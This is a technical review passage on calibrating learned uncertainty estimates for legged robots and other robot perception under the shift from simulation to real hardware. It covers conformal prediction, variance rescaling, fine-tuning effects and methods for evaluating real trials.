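The successful transfer fits the condition from the previous section that the same observation should be followed by the same average error in simulation and on real hardware. A blurred or featureless patch probably makes matching difficult for much the same reason in rendered and real images. A gap in a height map gives no comparable clue to the error, because the error depends on what the builders put behind the edge.

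Real training data did not guarantee calibration either. Fei and colleagues also trained a network to predict the errors that build up from integrating inertial sensor readings. Its predictions tended to be too small on new sequences. To correct this, they trained the whole network on one part of the training recordings, then adjusted only its uncertainty outputs on the rest. The predictions then followed the measured errors on five unseen EuRoC sequences, whereas an earlier network, AirIMU, was overconfident. Jordahn and colleagues had found the same method useful for networks that fit their training labels too closely.

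The complete system uses both kinds of covariance to estimate the initial speed and the direction of gravity, which a drone needs before it can track its motion. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on EuRoC and 80% on the harder VBR recordings, where VINS-Mono, a standard method with preset uncertainties, succeeded in less than 10%.

### When learned weights help

Cioffi and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?*, used real recordings to compare two ways of weighting point matches. They started with ORB-SLAM3, an established program that tracks a camera while building a map, and replaced its hand-designed point matching with a network trained on TartanAir. One version weighted every match equally, and the other weighted each match by the network's confidence.

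The recordings came from a racing drone that an expert pilot flew indoors and outdoors. A surveying instrument tracked a prism on the drone to provide the reference path. The program lost track in 5 of 10 recordings with equal weights, but never failed for visual reasons with learned weights, though missing camera frames interrupted two recordings. Cioffi and Scaramuzza scored only the parts of those two before the interruption.

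The benefit didn't extend to accuracy in the five recordings that both versions finished:

| Recording (camera facing forward) | Position error, equal weights | Position error, learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor, easy | 0.12 m | 0.07 m |
| Indoor, medium | 0.05 m | 0.07 m |
| Indoor, hard | 0.54 m | 0.20 m |
| Outdoor, easy | 0.31 m | 0.78 m |
| Outdoor, medium | 2.01 m | 2.32 m |

The learned weights made the error larger in three of the five. The weights seem to matter most when many matches are bad, as when the drone flew fast and low with its camera tilted towards the floor. The network's confidence dropped there, so the program could discount the bad matches. When most matches are good, the weights have less to correct, and errors in the weights may do harm.

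The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the learned weights. The version that used them also rejected any match with a confidence below 0.3 when it added points to the map, so some of the rescued flights may be due more to this filter than to the weights. Such a filter needs a good ranking of the matches and a suitable cutoff, but not a calibrated variance.

On 15 synthetic TartanAir sequences, both versions finished every run, and the learned weights lowered the average position error from 0.48 to 0.34 m. These results alone would have shown a modest gain in accuracy, but not the much larger effect on tracking failures.

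The network's confidence weights have no physical unit. Qiu and colleagues describe the weights in DROID-SLAM, the system that supplied this network, as independent of scale because they measure only how reliable one match is relative to another, so coverage is undefined for them. Such weights still kept a real drone's position estimate from failing, which is good evidence that calibration isn't necessary for this use.

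### Training on real measurements

Before networks trained on synthetic images became common in odometry, Buchanan, Dellaert and colleagues (2021) used real labels to teach a walking robot to predict its errors. For *Learning Inertial Odometry for Dynamic Legged Robot State Estimation*, they collected 2 hours and 16 minutes of data by walking an ANYmal over flat ground, foam, a lubricated whiteboard and an obstacle course while motion capture recorded its true position. From one second of inertial readings, their network estimates how far the robot moved and outputs a standard deviation for each of the three directions.

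Buchanan and colleagues trained the network on squared error for the first ten passes through the data, because it failed to converge when training started with the likelihood loss. They then switched to a version of the likelihood loss that limits the influence of outliers. A Kalman filter combined the network's output with the usual estimate from the legs and inertial sensor.

Adding the network reduced the filter's position error by 46% on average across the four kinds of terrain. The manufacturer's estimator was still more accurate on flat ground and on the obstacle course. When Buchanan and colleagues tested a system with cameras in a disused limestone mine, adding a network trained only in the laboratory reduced drift over 10 m stretches by 22%. They used the robot's lidar and an existing map of the mine as the reference.

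These comparisons introduce the displacement estimate and its variance at the same time, so they don't isolate the effect of the variance. A fixed variance might have worked equally well, but Buchanan and colleagues did not test one. They also did not report coverage, although motion capture supplied the true displacement for every laboratory test.

Using real labels doesn't remove the problems of simulated ones. When the training recordings contained no raised terrain, the network learned that the robot always stays at the same height, and the filter then ignored real climbs. The recordings acted as a prior, as a simulator's terrain generator does. The network also produces 20 estimates per second, each covering one second, so neighbouring estimates share most of their data. A filter that treats them as independent can therefore become overconfident, as with repeated predictions for a hidden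 map cell. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but do not analyse its effect.

### Object poses from touch

A robot hand faces a similar problem when it has to infer an object's position from a few contacts. *Tac2Pose* (2022) describes a model that learns in simulation to compare the shape of a contact patch with those that different object poses would produce. It outputs a probability for each pose, so the robot can combine several touches or rule out poses already known to be impossible. To make the real sensor's images resemble the simulated ones, the method first reduces them to masks that mark only where the object touches. The model then transfers directly to the real sensor. The masks can remove differences in lighting or colour between the two sensors, but an error in the contact outline would still affect the pose probabilities.

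*Diffusion-based Inverse Model of a Distributed Tactile Sensor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) tests an estimator that represents its belief as a cloud of possible object poses and uses a learned model to propose new ones after each contact. The proposals covered the possible poses less evenly in tests with real objects, which used five recordings per object and ten runs of the estimator on each recording. The paper attributes this to sensor effects missing from the model, which can produce unfamiliar readings and make the proposals collapse onto a few poses. Coverage here means how well the proposals spread over the possible poses, not how often an interval contains the truth. Still, a belief that no longer includes the correct pose will be overconfident until the estimator proposes that pose again.

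### How far each robot study got

The table gives the highest grade each study reached with real sensors. A result counts as a weighting test only if the researchers compared learned weights with fixed ones on real data.

| Study | What the uncertainty describes | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | Terrain heights | Sensible behaviour |
| Schneider and colleagues | Future reward | Task success |
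| Rana and colleagues | Choice of action | Task success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heights in the elevation map | Task success |
| Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues | Pose of a pushed box | Task success |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Friction and centre of mass of a puck | Task success |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Displacement of the robot | Task success |
| Qiu and colleagues | Positions of matched points | Task success |
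| Cioffi and Scaramuzza | Reliability of matched points | Better results from weighting |
| Fei and colleagues | Pose of the camera | Average errors compared with predictions, just short of coverage |

The two studies that measured more than task success both concern a sensor's own motion, which motion capture or a surveying instrument can record while the robot moves. Checking a belief about hidden terrain takes more preparation, because someone has to survey the course as well as track the robot so that each estimated height can be compared with the true one.

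The earlier friction tests by Margolis and colleagues and motion-capture recordings by Youm and colleagues each had a reference but no learned uncertainty to compare with it.

### Terrain labels in a search-and-rescue arena

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues compared models' confidence with the true labels on real images. They used 1,240 images of a disaster-training arena, some rendered in a simulator and the rest photographed in a physical copy. The test sets contained 52 rendered images and 72 photographs. The true labels came from people, who outlined the ground, grass, gravel and wood in every image.

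The study tested two existing networks from a four-legged rescue robot. BCPNN, a brain-inspired classifier, assigns a terrain type to small square patches. YOLOv8m-seg outlines objects and surfaces and leaves the rest of the image unlabelled. To measure calibration error, Argüello Ron and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

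| Network and images | Accuracy | Calibration error | Share of pixels labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPNN, simulated | 60.4% | 0.385 | Does not apply |
| BCPNN, real | 58.1% | 0.403 | Does not apply |
| YOLO, simulated | 54.0% | 0.448 | 6.0% |
| YOLO, real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 1.0% |

BCPNN was already badly overconfident on simulated patches, where its average confidence was about 99% but its accuracy was 60%. Moving to real images increased its calibration error by only 0.018. When Argüello Ron and colleagues accounted for the similarity of patches from the same image, the 95% interval for that change ran from −0.022 to +0.059, so the data can't establish that calibration got worse.

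YOLO's calibration seems to have improved greatly, but it labelled only a sixth as much of each scene, mostly the easy pixels. A robot that relied on the low calibration error would have a trustworthy label for 1% of its view and no label for the rest. The same could happen with a height map if researchers measured coverage only where the robot was confident enough to output a height.

Argüello Ron and colleagues next fitted corrections on simulated validation images and applied them to the photographs. One of these, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which moderates extreme confidence. It reduced BCPNN's error on real images from 0.403 to 0.067 but raised YOLO's from 0.035 to 0.642. The correction had lowered YOLO's confidence to suit its many mistakes in simulation, but the few pixels YOLO labelled in the photographs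 were nearly all correct.

### Why the prediction sets contained every class

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single probability, was also tried. In the basic form, called split conformal prediction, engineers use labelled calibration data to pick a cutoff so that the set contains the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to come from the same distribution.

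The version in this study scores each calibration case by sorting the classes from most to least probable and adding up the probabilities until it reaches the true class. The 90% cutoff is roughly the value that 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new image, the set includes every class whose running total is no higher than the cutoff.

This procedure does not work with BCPNN because the network puts nearly all of its probability on one class. If it gives gravel a probability of 0.99999999, the score is almost exactly 1 whether the correct answer is gravel or grass. In the calibration data, 87% of the scores were within one ten-millionth of 1, so the cutoff was 1 at every level tested. No running total can exceed 1, so every set contained all five of the network's classes (four terrain types and a background class). The sets had 100% coverage but gave the robot no information.

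Weighted conformal prediction is meant to handle a change of setting by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new images. It produced the same full sets, because reweighting cannot help when nearly all the scores are identical. The same failure occurred on simulated images, so the sim-to-real gap did not cause it.

Softening the probabilities first made the sets somewhat more useful. At a target of 90%, they contained about four of the five classes and covered 86% of simulated cases and 93% of real ones. Another method, adaptive conformal inference, came within one percentage point of every target on the real images, with an average of 3.5 classes per set at the 90% level. After each prediction, it checks whether the set contained the true label and adjusts the next set accordingly, but a robot searching a collapsed building doesn't receive the true labels. The feedback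 also pushes coverage towards the target even for a poor classifier, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier's own confidence.

The study measures calibration error on real photographs, but only from one arena, and only for predicted labels, not heights or poses. The networks did not control a robot during the test, so their mistakes couldn't affect the images.

### Disagreement in a learned simulator

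Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured coverage for ANYmal D in detail, but used simulated data rather than a physical robot. A learned simulator is a network that predicts the robot's next body state from its recent states and joint commands, so that a policy can train on predicted motion. The audit concerns how wrong those predictions may be, which is a different kind of uncertainty from a policy's belief about something hidden in the present, such as the floor beyond an edge.

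The simulator Singh audited has five output heads and uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty. During policy training, a penalty proportional to the disagreement discourages the policy from exploiting states that the simulator predicts badly. Singh ran the simulator forward on its own predictions and compared the results with recorded motion.

The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, or two seconds of motion. Part of that correlation arises because both the error and the disagreement grow as the simulator runs. When Singh compared cases from the same run and the same depth, the correlation was 0.42, still clearly above zero.

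The scale of the disagreement was far too small. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the prediction should contain 68% of the outcomes, but it contained 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 and by 42 after 368. Checking only one step ahead would therefore have greatly understated the problem.

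Singh identified several causes of the low coverage. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The program also feeds the average of their predictions back to all of them at every step, which prevents their forecasts from drifting apart. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage after 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. Fitting a separate multiplier for each forecast length brought one-standard-deviation coverage to within ten points of its target. The 95% intervals still contained only 84% of outcomes after 100 steps, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

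Each head also predicts a variance of its own, but the loss makes that variance useless. Instead of the likelihood, the program minimizes the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution. For a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\right] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

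The training loss is smallest when the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0, however noisy the data is. In the released simulator, the error after a single step was 1,827 times the predicted standard deviation. A likelihood loss recovered the right noise level on artificial data with known noise, but on the robot data it still gave nearly the same variance for every input.

Singh then tested which measurements could predict whether a simulator would produce a policy that walks. He compared 19 versions of the simulator, the original and 18 copies with further training, and evaluated the policies they produced in a separate physics model. He also ran an existing, reliable policy inside each version and recorded how much the heads disagreed. Lower disagreement correlated with better walking (rank correlation 0.84). Prediction error eight steps ahead ranked the versions partly in reverse,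 since all 18 copies had lower error than the original but 13 of them produced policies that failed.

The result comes from a secondary test. All 19 versions descend from the same network, so disagreement may only have measured how far additional training had moved each copy from the simulator in which the reliable policy learned to walk.

The scale of the disagreement differed between simulators. While the reliable policy walked, the original simulator's heads disagreed by 0.46 on average, compared with 1.08 to 2.04 in simulators that Singh trained from scratch. With the same penalty setting, a policy in one of the new simulators learned to end its imagined episodes almost immediately, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward it could get by walking.

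## Correcting the estimate with data from the real robot

Singh brought a learned simulator's intervals closer to their targets by multiplying them by factors fitted to recorded motion. An engineer can correct an uncertainty head on a physical robot in the same way if measurements of the true values are available. Other methods need only unlabelled recordings, but they rely on assumptions in place of those measurements.

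### One factor from twenty runs

Suppose an engineer surveys 20 courses and runs the robot once over each. From each run she records one height error $e_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ the head predicted for it. The mean of $e_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ estimates the factor by which the predicted variances are too small. If the mean is 4, she doubles every predicted standard deviation.

Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of this factor. For Gaussian errors its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/20}$, or 32%, so a measured factor of 4 has a standard error of about 1.3. The corrected variances will still be much closer to the truth than variances that are four times too small.

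She should check the average signed error before rescaling. With the tilted camera from the earlier example, heights are 3 cm too high on average, with 2 cm of scatter. Rescaling alone raises the predicted error to 3.6 cm. She can estimate the offset to within about 0.45 cm from twenty runs, so subtracting it first leaves an error close to 2 cm.

### Conformal prediction with few runs

A corrected variance gives correct intervals only if the errors follow the assumed distribution. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption, but it gave useless prediction sets in the search-and-rescue study, where nearly all the scores were identical. *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (Feldman and Romano, 2024) describes the standard split procedure, which works as follows for an uncertainty head.

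1. Keep $n$ real runs out of all training.
2. For each run, compute the normalized error $|e_i|/\sigma_i$.
3. Sort the $n$ values. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and call it $q$.
4. For a new case, use the interval from $\hat y - q\sigma$ to $\hat y + q\sigma$.

For 90% coverage from 20 runs, $q$ is the 19th smallest normalized error, because $(20+1)\times 0.9 = 18.9$, which rounds up to 19. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the other 20, its normalized error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 errors, so it falls at or below $q$ with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. Using the 18th value would give only 85.7%. If $q$ is 3.1 and the head predicts an error of 2 cm, the interval extends 6.2 cm each way, compared with 3.3 cm under the Gaussian formula.

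For a coverage target of 99%, the engineer would need at least 99 runs to get a finite interval. With only 20 runs, the formula calls for the 21st value, which doesn't exist. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. About one in ten laboratories that follow this procedure with 20 runs will get intervals whose true coverage is below 82%.

Conformal prediction can't supply information that the head lacks. Estimator A from the earlier example always outputs 5 cm, while the errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm on open ground and 7 cm near edges. With plenty of calibration data, conformal prediction produces intervals of ±9 cm for A. These cover 90% of cases overall, but nearly all cases on open ground and only 80% near edges.

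### Why frames don't count as runs

The argument about the 21 places fails if the calibration cases are frames from a single run, because they aren't independent.

Suppose each run has its own height offset, with a standard deviation of 3 cm across runs, and each frame adds independent noise of 1 cm. The engineer records 3,000 frames in a run whose offset is 0.5 cm. If the head predicts the same error for every frame, the conformal interval extends about 1.8 cm each way. It covers 90% of further frames from that run, but only 44% of frames from new runs. Recording 30,000 frames in the same run would not help, because they would all share one offset.

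The engineer can fix this by using one value per run. If that value is the normalized error of a randomly chosen frame, the intervals have the stated coverage for a random frame of a new run. If it is the largest normalized error in the run, the intervals hold for every frame of a new run with 90% probability. The second choice is closer to what collision planning requires, but its intervals are wider.

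### When the hard cases have no true value

Even a well-equipped laboratory may be unable to measure ground truth where the robot's errors are largest. For instance, a surveying instrument needs a line of sight, which obstacles block more often near edges than on open floor. Calibrating only on the measured points then gives too much weight to easy cases.

Feldman and Romano correct this kind of shift with privileged information $Z$ that explains which labels are missing or wrong. A labelled case with privileged value $z$ gets the weight

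$$w(z) = \frac{P(\text{label is clean})}{P(\text{label is clean} \mid Z = z)}.$$

Suppose half the points lie near edges, which the building plan shows but the robot has no access to. The instrument measures 90% of the points on open ground and 30% of those near edges, or 60% overall. The weights are 0.67 on open ground and 2 near edges, so each measured point near an edge counts three times as much as one on open ground.

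Ordinary weighted conformal prediction also needs the weight of the new case, which depends on its unknown $Z$. Feldman and Romano's method treats each calibration case in turn as if it were the new one and computes the threshold it would have received. It then uses a high quantile of these thresholds, such as the 99th percentile, as the threshold for every new case. To preserve the 90% guarantee, it computes each calibration case's threshold for 91% coverage.

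In tests on six datasets with 20% of the labels removed, ordinary conformal prediction covered too few cases. Estimating $Z$ and then applying the weights gave needlessly wide intervals that covered about 95%. The new method covered 90%, with intervals about as wide as those of a method given $Z$.

The guarantee requires that, once $Z$ is known, whether a label is clean does not depend on the observation or the true value. It also requires that the probabilities in the weights are known and that every kind of case has some chance of a clean label. The six tests used the true probabilities. Feldman and Romano had to estimate them for a set of photographs with human labelling mistakes, and coverage there was slightly above the target.

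The method still needs true values from the real robot for some cases, and it corrects only for differences between the cases that have them and the cases that don't, so it can't close the gap between simulator and robot by itself. Applying it to simulated labels would require a recorded quantity that explains the entire difference between simulation and reality, and a simulator can't record an effect it doesn't model.

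### Rescaling variances without true values

A robot with several sensors can check them against each other instead of against ground truth. *AirLeg* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that tracks its position with a stereo camera, an inertial sensor and its legs.

Xu and colleagues use a network to estimate the body's motion from the last 50 readings of the inertial sensor, joints and foot forces. It outputs a linear velocity, a correction to the gyroscope and six log-variances, one for each component of linear and angular velocity. They train it with the Gaussian likelihood loss on about 80 hours of simulated walking per robot, with randomized terrain, gaits, masses, motors and noise.

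They then adapt the network to the real robot with recordings that have no true positions, repeating two steps.

1. An optimizer finds the camera positions and the map of visible points that best fit both the images and the network's predicted motion.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its predicted motion places those map points where the images show them. Most of the network stays frozen, to preserve what it learned in simulation.

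The leg estimate thus helps correct the map used to train it. When Xu and colleagues used positions from vision alone as fixed labels, the final position error was 45% larger, because the network learned the errors in those positions.

The second step has no term that trains the variances. The predicted variances would need correction even if each were right, because the system calculates the uncertainty of a movement between two camera frames by adding up the velocity variances as if the errors at successive moments were independent. Suppose the velocity error is 0.05 m/s and the network runs 100 times a second. After one second, independent errors give a position error of 0.5 cm. If the error is the same throughout the second, the position error is 5 cm, and the variance is 100 times larger.

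Variance component estimation, a method from surveying, corrects the scale. After each fit, every measurement has a residual, the difference between the measurement and the value that the fitted path implies. For a group $g$ of measurements, such as the leg estimates, let $q_g$ be the sum of squared residuals, each divided by its current variance. The correction factor is approximately

$$\hat\beta_g \approx \frac{q_g}{\nu_g}, \qquad \nu_g = m_g - \mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}H_g),$$

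where $m_g$ is the number of residuals in the group. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly all the measurements together determine the path, and $H_g$ is the group's contribution to it. The trace allows for the fact that fitting a path to the measurements makes their residuals smaller than their true errors. If the legs supply 300 residuals and the fit absorbs 100 of them, the sum should be about 200. A sum of 800 means that the variances should be about four times larger. This is the normalized squared error again, with the fitted path in place of the truth.

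During a run, the system keeps separate factors for rotation, horizontal movement, vertical movement and the height constraint from the feet. It updates them gradually and limits how far they can get from their original values.

### What the adaptation achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 17 outdoor and indoor recordings from an ANYmal D. A surveying instrument supplied the reference path, which they used only for scoring.

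| Version | Average position error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation to real data | 0.537 m |
| Half an hour of real data | about 0.23 m |
| Full system, 3.5 hours of real data | 0.189 m |
| Full system without variance rescaling | 0.211 m |
| Full system without online adaptation | 0.209 m |
| Full system with fixed visual labels | 0.274 m |

Half an hour of unlabelled walking gave 88% of the improvement that came from all the data. Rescaling the variances cut the error by a further 10%, mostly on recordings with poor visibility or with slippery or soft ground, which is evidence that the rescaled weights are better than the original ones. But these figures all measure position error, and Xu and colleagues don't report coverage, so the results, like those of the earlier weighting tests, can't be used to check the overall scale of the variances.

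The place where the robot collected the data hardly mattered. A network adapted on forest trails was more accurate in the city than one adapted on a smaller amount of city data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the adaptation mainly corrects differences between the simulated and real robot, which are present on every terrain. If they are right, a variance correction fitted in one place might also work in others, but nobody has tested this.

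As the robot walks, a small add-on with about 1,300 trainable parameters keeps learning from the fused position estimates and adjusts only the linear velocity estimate. The uncertainty head takes the network's original features as input, so its outputs don't change as the velocity estimate improves. Only the rescaling factors can adjust the uncertainty to match the smaller errors, and each factor applies across all situations.

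### Two sensors reveal only a sum

Suppose the camera and the legs both measure the same movement, and their errors are independent. The variance of the difference between the two measurements is then the sum of the two error variances. If that sum is 25 cm², the legs could have a variance of 16 cm² and the camera 9 cm², or the reverse. Collecting more of these differences would not reveal which is correct.

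Xu and colleagues therefore trust the camera's reported variance during a run and assign the rest of the total to the legs. If the total is 25 cm² and the camera's reported variance is 9, the legs are assigned 16. If the camera's true variance is 16 and the legs' is 9, the two values have been swapped. The system then gives the legs 36% of the weight instead of 64%, and the combined estimate has a variance of 7.7 cm², while the formula gives 5.8. Darkness and blur make this mistake more likely, unless the camera's reported variance rises along with its errors.

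Shared errors are harder to notice. Suppose the variances are 16 for the legs and 9 for the camera, but the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The difference then has a variance of 13 instead of 25, and subtracting the camera's 9 leaves 4 for the legs instead of 16. The legs and camera in *AirLeg* may well share errors, since the leg network learned from the camera's map and the leg estimate helps to track the camera. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula neglects the second of these links.

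A third sensor whose errors are independent of the other two would make it possible to calculate each sensor's error variance. If the differences between the three pairs of sensors have variances of 25, 20 and 13, the sensors' own error variances must be 16, 9 and 4. An offset common to all three sensors would still go undetected.

The same ambiguity affects heights. When a foot seems to stand 3 cm below the mapped ground, it may have sunk in, or the robot's height estimate may be wrong. *AirLeg* assumes that sinking changes slowly, so that neighbouring footsteps share one offset. The estimated offset averaged about 4 cm on mud and 2 cm on snow, and stayed within 2 mm on city ground. Those values are plausible, but the offset also includes errors in the camera's depth and the leg measurements.

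*Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision*, by Kulkarni, Du and Huang (2026), uses no simulator. A small network learns to estimate the body's velocity from joint measurements, using labels from a camera system. A Kalman filter updates the network's weights and tracks their uncertainty, which gives a variance for each velocity estimate. When the camera fails, the robot relies on this network. The approach assumes that the camera and legs don't fail together, and the network drifted badly going down stairs when it had been trained only on flat ground and going up stairs. The variance covers noise in the joint sensors and uncertainty about the weights, but has no separate term for a slipping foot.

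### Updating the estimate but not its variance

Real data can also make an estimator worse in places where the robot collected none. *TRACE* (Kong, Kim and Hwangbo, 2026) trained a network in simulation to estimate the motion of the quadruped Raibo2, then fine-tuned it on 15 minutes of outdoor walking on grass and flat ground, with labels from a lidar-based position estimate. One version updated only the recurrent layer and the output layers, and another updated the whole network. Motion capture then measured the position errors on four indoor surfaces.

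| Surface | No fine-tuning | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.205 m | 0.088 m | 0.152 m |
| Rough | 0.244 m | 0.166 m | 0.233 m |
| Slippery | 0.167 m | 0.115 m | 0.225 m |
| Soft | 0.204 m | 0.153 m | 0.271 m |

Partial fine-tuning improved the estimates on every surface. On slippery and soft ground, which differed most from the new training data, full fine-tuning made them worse than no fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues conclude that updating the whole network overfitted it to the outdoor recordings.

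Their network has no variance output, but the results suggest how fine-tuning would affect the accuracy of one. Suppose a variance head had been correct on each surface before fine-tuning, and the errors it describes then changed in proportion to the position errors. After partial fine-tuning, its variances would be too large on every surface, and the correction factor would range from 0.19 on the flat floor to 0.56 on the soft one. After full fine-tuning, the factor would be 0.55 on the flat floor and 1.8 on the slippery one. An engineer who measured the factor on the flat floor and applied it everywhere would shrink variances that were already too small for slippery ground.

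Fine-tuning can also change the head's outputs by accident. If it alters the layers that feed the head, the old head receives features it was not trained on, and its outputs may move in any direction. The safest course is to recalibrate after every update to the estimate, using runs that were not used in the update. Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned the variance output of an older network, Legolas, along with its pose estimate, but they evaluated only its motion estimates.

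### Correcting the simulator instead

An engineer can also use real recordings to change the simulator and then retrain in it. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, whose method first appeared in 2025, distinguish two faults in a simulator. It may have the wrong value for a setting such as friction, or it may lack an effect altogether. They write the robot's next state as

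$$s_{t+1} = f_\psi(s_t, a_t \mid e) + g_\phi(s_t, a_t \mid e) + \epsilon,$$

where $f_\psi$ is the simulator with settings $\psi$, $e$ is the terrain, $g_\phi$ is the remaining error and $\epsilon$ is noise. The residual $\phi$ includes both unexplained motion and the difference between the perceived and true terrain.

The simulator produces pairs of recordings for training, each with a noisy version that the robot would observe and a clean, privileged version. A network learns from these pairs to output a distribution over $\psi$ and $\phi$ given what the robot observed. When a detector flags unusual motion on the real robot, the system draws many samples from this distribution, sets up a simulator for each sample and fine-tunes the policy in those simulators.

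The physical test used a four-wheeled robot with a broken front-left axle. On snow, the inferred damping of that wheel averaged zero, as it should for a wheel that spins freely. Over 27 runs per method on rough outdoor terrain, the policy succeeded in 70% with the full method, 52% without the residuals and 26% when it learned directly from the real data. The gap between 70% and 26% is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 52% is only five runs. The physical test is therefore weak evidence that the residuals help, although they also raised the reward in all ten simulated comparisons.

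A corrected simulator could provide better labels for an uncertainty head, because the errors used as labels would come from simulations that fit the robot's own motion. Yu and Liu retrain only the policy, and two of their choices can help it learn quickly but can also make the spread of the sampled settings too small as a measure of uncertainty. They use a second network that narrows the spread when this helps the policy earn reward. They also explain that the distribution they learn online is the true posterior multiplied by the ratio of their starting distribution to the prior, and they use it without removing that ratio.

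The residuals have no true value on the real robot. Yu and Liu add that a short recording may fit several combinations of settings and residuals, so they judge the inferred values by how well the policy performs. The terrain errors the network can generate also depend on the sensor noise in its simulated training pairs.

### Unlabelled photographs

Researchers have long adapted image classifiers using labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. In *AUGCAL*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that this can improve accuracy while making the remaining mistakes more confident. Their main example was labelling street scenes after training on images from a video game. The score for overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, rose from 53.0 for a network trained only on synthetic images to 75.6 for the best adapted one, compared with about 81 for training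 on real images. The better-adapted networks were also more overconfident when they were wrong, for example when they labelled a sidewalk as road.

The remedy replaces the ordinary synthetic training images with strongly altered versions, chosen to bring them closer to real photographs. It also adds a loss that penalizes a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on those altered images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this improves calibration on real images and lowers overconfidence in wrong labels without reducing accuracy.

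The calibration labels still come from the synthetic images, so the method works only to the extent that similar synthetic and real images are equally hard to label.

### The cost of checking

Every correction needs a check on the real robot, and a reliable check needs many runs. If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 6.7 percentage points with 20 independent runs and 3 points with 100. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) propose using simulators to learn more from each real trial.

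Their method estimates the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as a failure rate. Coverage fits this form too, with a score of 1 when the interval contains the true value. Before each real trial, the simulators predict whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and the method places a bet $b_t$ between 0 and 1 on that prediction. If the bet is zero, it skips the trial. The final estimate is the average of the real results, each weighted by its bet:

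$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_t b_t\,\psi_t}{\sum_t b_t},$$

where $\psi_t$ is the score in trial $t$. The ideal bet is large when the expected gain is large and the outcome is predictable. In practice, the method keeps a collection of randomized simulators and gives more influence to those that have predicted well. No money is involved, but the method tracks an imaginary balance, and its growth indicates whether the bets are informative.

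Importance sampling runs more real trials under the conditions that matter most, then corrects for having chosen them. Prediction-powered inference averages many simulator predictions and uses real trials to estimate their bias. Both of these established methods work better the more closely the simulator matches reality, but betting can benefit from a simulator that gets details wrong, as long as it still predicts the direction of the next result.

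Unequal weights can also bias the estimate. Mahboob and colleagues prove that betting beats a plain average of $n$ trials exactly when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2 \;>\; \Big(\sum_t w_t\,\beta(w_t)\Big)^2.$$

Here $w_t$ is the bet divided by the sum of all bets, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance among trials with weight $w_t$. The bias $\beta(w_t)$ is the difference between the average score at that weight and the overall average. The left side is the reduction in variance, and the right side is the squared bias.

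Giving predictable runs more weight is especially likely to bias a coverage test, because those runs tend to be the ones with good coverage. Suppose coverage is 99% on open ground and 81% near edges, with half of the runs in each. With 20 runs, giving the open-ground runs three times the weight of the others reduces the typical error of the coverage estimate from 6.7 to 6.0 points. Weighting each run by the inverse of its variance, a ratio of about 16 to 1, increases the error to 8.5 points. With 100 runs, even the three-to-one weights give a larger typical error than the plain average, 4.8 points against 3, because more runs reduce the variance but leave the bias unchanged.
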